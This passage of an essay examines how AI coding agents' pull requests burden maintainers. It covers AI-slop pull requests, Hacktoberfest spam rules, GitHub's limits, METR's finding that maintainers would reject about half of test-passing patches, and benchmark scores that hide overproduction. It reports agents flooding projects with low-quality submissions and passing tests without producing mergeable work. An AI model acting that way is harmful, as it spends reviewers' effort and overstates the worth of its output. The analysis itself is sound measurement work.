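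But many of the reviewers are now AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71 percent of agent pull requests had a review and that people took part in 42 percent of those reviews, so only about 30 percent of agent pull requests had any recorded human review. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can look at code without leaving a comment.

The time a pull request stays open is a poor measure of the effort needed to check it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Java projects, found that pull requests written with agents changed more lines than human ones (a median of 93 against 52), yet developers merged them faster (a median of 0.6 hours against 9.7). The median project had only three stars and three people opening pull requests, so much of this speed may come from developers approving their own agents' work. When people do review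 AI-written code, it seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

Review time and unreviewed merges can rise together. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. Faros AI compared organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31 percent more pull requests were merged without any review.

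### A shirt for four pull requests

These datasets only describe what agents submit. Hacktoberfest, an event the cloud company DigitalOcean runs every October, shows how people respond to a reward for submitting. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt or a planted tree to anyone who made four valid pull requests to open-source projects. This is a summed score capped at four, so a fifth pull request earned no further reward, but 169,886 people took part.

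A YouTube video showed people how to make trivial pull requests, and thousands followed it. Domenic, a maintainer of the HTML Standard's repository, counted about four spam pull requests an hour there before October began. Each one could notify the 485 people watching the repository. A maintainer then had to open, judge and close it, label it as spam, lock the discussion and report the sender.

At first, a pull request counted unless a maintainer labelled it as spam in time. Domenic pointed out that spammers could keep trying other projects until they found a maintainer who didn't label their pull requests in time. On 3 October, DigitalOcean (2020) changed the rules so that a pull request counted only if a maintainer had marked it as accepted for the event, or if it went to a project that had opted in and a maintainer there merged or approved it.

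Suppose 90 percent of spam had counted under the old rule and 2 percent did under the new one. A spammer would need four or five attempts to earn a shirt under the old rule and 200 under the new one. At five minutes per attempt, the time needed would rise from about 22 minutes to almost 17 hours. This would deter most people who only wanted a shirt, but an AI agent could easily write 200 trivial changes.

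In 2021 DigitalOcean also began to ban people who sent several spam pull requests, and it put less emphasis on the shirt. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, based on an interview with the event's organiser, reports that participation fell and that maintainers saw better contributions, but it doesn't separate the effects of the changes. Stricter acceptance couldn't stop everyone, because some participants had created fake projects and approved their friends' pull requests.

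### Maintainers limit pull requests

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as AI slop. It found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, of which maintainers merged 11. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May. Only 76 projects had any, and two accounted for 42 percent of the total. The true number is higher, since many maintainers close such pull requests without calling them slop.

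GitHub (2026) responded in February by letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. In June it added a less drastic option, limiting how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. An agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the person running it. GitHub argues in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that contributors who can have only a few pull requests open have to choose their best work, which is the main argument for a budget. A maintainer of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says there that the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again.

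A limit on open pull requests is looser than a monthly limit, because each rejection lets the contributor open another. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged slop within about six and a half hours. At that speed, someone limited to one open pull request could send about 110 a month. arXiv avoids this problem by limiting both active submissions and the monthly total.

Most of the slop also came from people who submitted little of it. Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 authors, most of whom had opened only one such pull request. Even limiting each person to one per project, for life, would have left about 1,200 of the 1,786 pull requests. GitHub's limit should therefore work best against a few heavy submitters. The company is also looking for ways to catch people who spread pull requests across many projects.

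The video game engine project Godot instead restricted newcomers in June 2026, requiring anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it teaches someone who may later become a maintainer. Comments on an AI agent's work don't have that benefit, and the project now bans substantial AI-written code. The number of merged pull requests doesn't measure this benefit, because a newcomer can learn a lot from one that maintainers reject.

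The team behind ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, does not pay for contributions that AI mainly produced, and it considers AI-written pull requests only for problems it has already agreed to fix. In November 2026 it ended its paid contributor programme (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

Other projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, refuse outside pull requests and have their maintainers run their own agents, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). The maintainers then have to review the code they generate, so they have little reason to generate too much.

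### Ranking employees by AI use

Some companies have tracked how much AI their employees use, which is an even worse measure of value than the number of pull requests. Amazon's KiroRank dashboard scored employees by their activity on the company's coding platform. Some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. One did so after being criticised in a performance review for using too little AI, Mediaweek reports. Amazon closed the dashboard on 29 May 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that the dashboard was a test version only some employees had used.

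An employee at Meta built a similar ranking that covered more than 85,000 colleagues. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says the top-ranked employee used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth roughly $1.4 million at list prices. Someone who finished the same work with a tenth of the tokens would have ranked lower.

The incentive lasted only while the companies were willing to pay for it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta, Uber, AT&T and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use because of the cost.

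### Passing the tests and getting merged

Benchmarks can use tests instead of maintainers to judge code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests to check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

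METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real pull requests. The patches came from five models, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they did not know which patches were human-written.

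The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR treated 68 percent as a full score. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

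METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change. This seems to be the smaller flaw. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

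### One try, any try or every try

Benchmarks that let an agent attempt each task several times can combine the results in different ways. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected scores are:

- one scored submission: p
- success in any of k tries (often called pass@k): 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- success in all k tries (often called pass^k): pᵏ

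With p at 0.6 and k at 5, the agent scores 60 percent on a single submission, 99 percent if at least one of five must succeed, and 8 percent if all five must. The table compares this agent with one that always solves half the tasks and solves the others 20 percent of the time.

| Score | 60% chance on every task | 100% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One submission | 60% | 60% |
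| Any of five | 99% | 84% |
| All five | 8% | 50% |

The two agents look identical on one submission. The first is more useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct attempt, and the second to someone who needs reliable results and knows which tasks that agent can do.

Scores that count a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds hide overproduction most. An agent with a 10 percent chance on each try scores 65 percent with ten tries, even though nine out of ten attempts are wrong. This does little harm if a computer can pick out the correct attempt, as it can with a complete proof in Lean. But if a maintainer has to read the attempts one by one until one works, they read 6.5 per task on average. If checking each attempt takes effort worth 0.25 of a solved task, the maintainer puts in effort worth 1.63 solved tasks to gain 0.65.

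If an agent gets credit for a task only when every attempt succeeds, one wrong attempt lowers its score. But the benchmark sets the number of attempts, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have known when to stop.

Allowing only one submission per task prevents an agent from flooding any one task, but overproduction across tasks can still go unnoticed. Suppose one agent submits a patch for all 500 problems and solves 300, while another declines 190 problems, submits 310 patches and solves 290. The first scores 60 percent and the second 58 percent. If each solved problem is worth 1 to the recipient and checking each patch subtracts 0.25, the first agent's work is worth 175 and the second's 212.5. Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, SWE-bench Verified doesn't penalize wrong patches, and unlike the trading contests, it has no fee for each action.

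### Money earned and false alarms

Some benchmarks add up money instead of tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from 2025, uses real freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total and credits a model with the price of each job it completes. This gives a model less credit for trivial work than a plain count would, because easy jobs usually pay less. But failed submissions still don't reduce the model's total.

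Suppose two agents each successfully complete 40 jobs that pay $250. Both earn $10,000, so the benchmark would rank them equally. But one submitted work for 50 jobs and the other for 400. If a client needs half an hour to check each submission, at $50 an hour, checking costs $1,250 for the first agent and $10,000 for the second.

AI systems also review code, and counting the bugs they find would reward them for flagging everything. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, therefore consider the signal-to-noise ratio of AI reviewers as well as merge rates. The F1 score described earlier also accounts for false alarms. If a program has ten bugs, a reviewer that finds five and raises five false alarms has an F1 of 0.50, while one that finds eight and raises 24 false alarms has an F1 of 0.38.

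Whether the first reviewer is better depends on how much effort it takes to check a comment. If finding a bug is worth 1 and checking each comment subtracts 0.25, the first reviewer is worth 2.5 and the second 0. If checking subtracts only 0.05, the first is worth 4.5 and the second 6.4. F1 accounts for false alarms, but it fixes the trade-off between them and missed bugs, which won't suit every project.

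### What benchmark authors could publish

Readers could work out this trade-off for themselves if benchmark authors published the number of submissions, the valid rate and the checking cost. If an agent makes N submissions with a valid rate of v, each valid one is worth b and checking any submission costs c, the value to the recipient is

N × (v·b − c).

A company with quick automatic checks and a volunteer project with two tired maintainers could then each use their own values for b and c, and might choose different agents.

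The number of submissions should include everything that someone has to check. Attempts that the agent discards should be counted separately, since they use computing time but no reviewer's time. The valid rate needs a clear denominator, as Copilot's acceptance rates of 38, 45 and 68 percent show. It should also be based on people's judgments of at least a sample of the work, because the rate of passing tests can differ so much from the rate of getting merged.

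The effort spent on checking is the hardest of these to measure, but researchers have started to measure it. METR's maintainers recorded how long they spent on each patch. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured how many tokens AI reviewers used on 465 agent-written pull requests. Where people and AI systems share the reviewing, benchmark authors would need to report both time and tokens.

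An agent can still overproduce while its overall valid rate stays above the checking cost. If agents had to state their confidence in each submission, benchmark authors could publish a separate valid rate for the least confident half. For the agent that files all ten bug reports, that rate would be 0.10, below the checking cost of 0.25, although its overall rate is 0.35.
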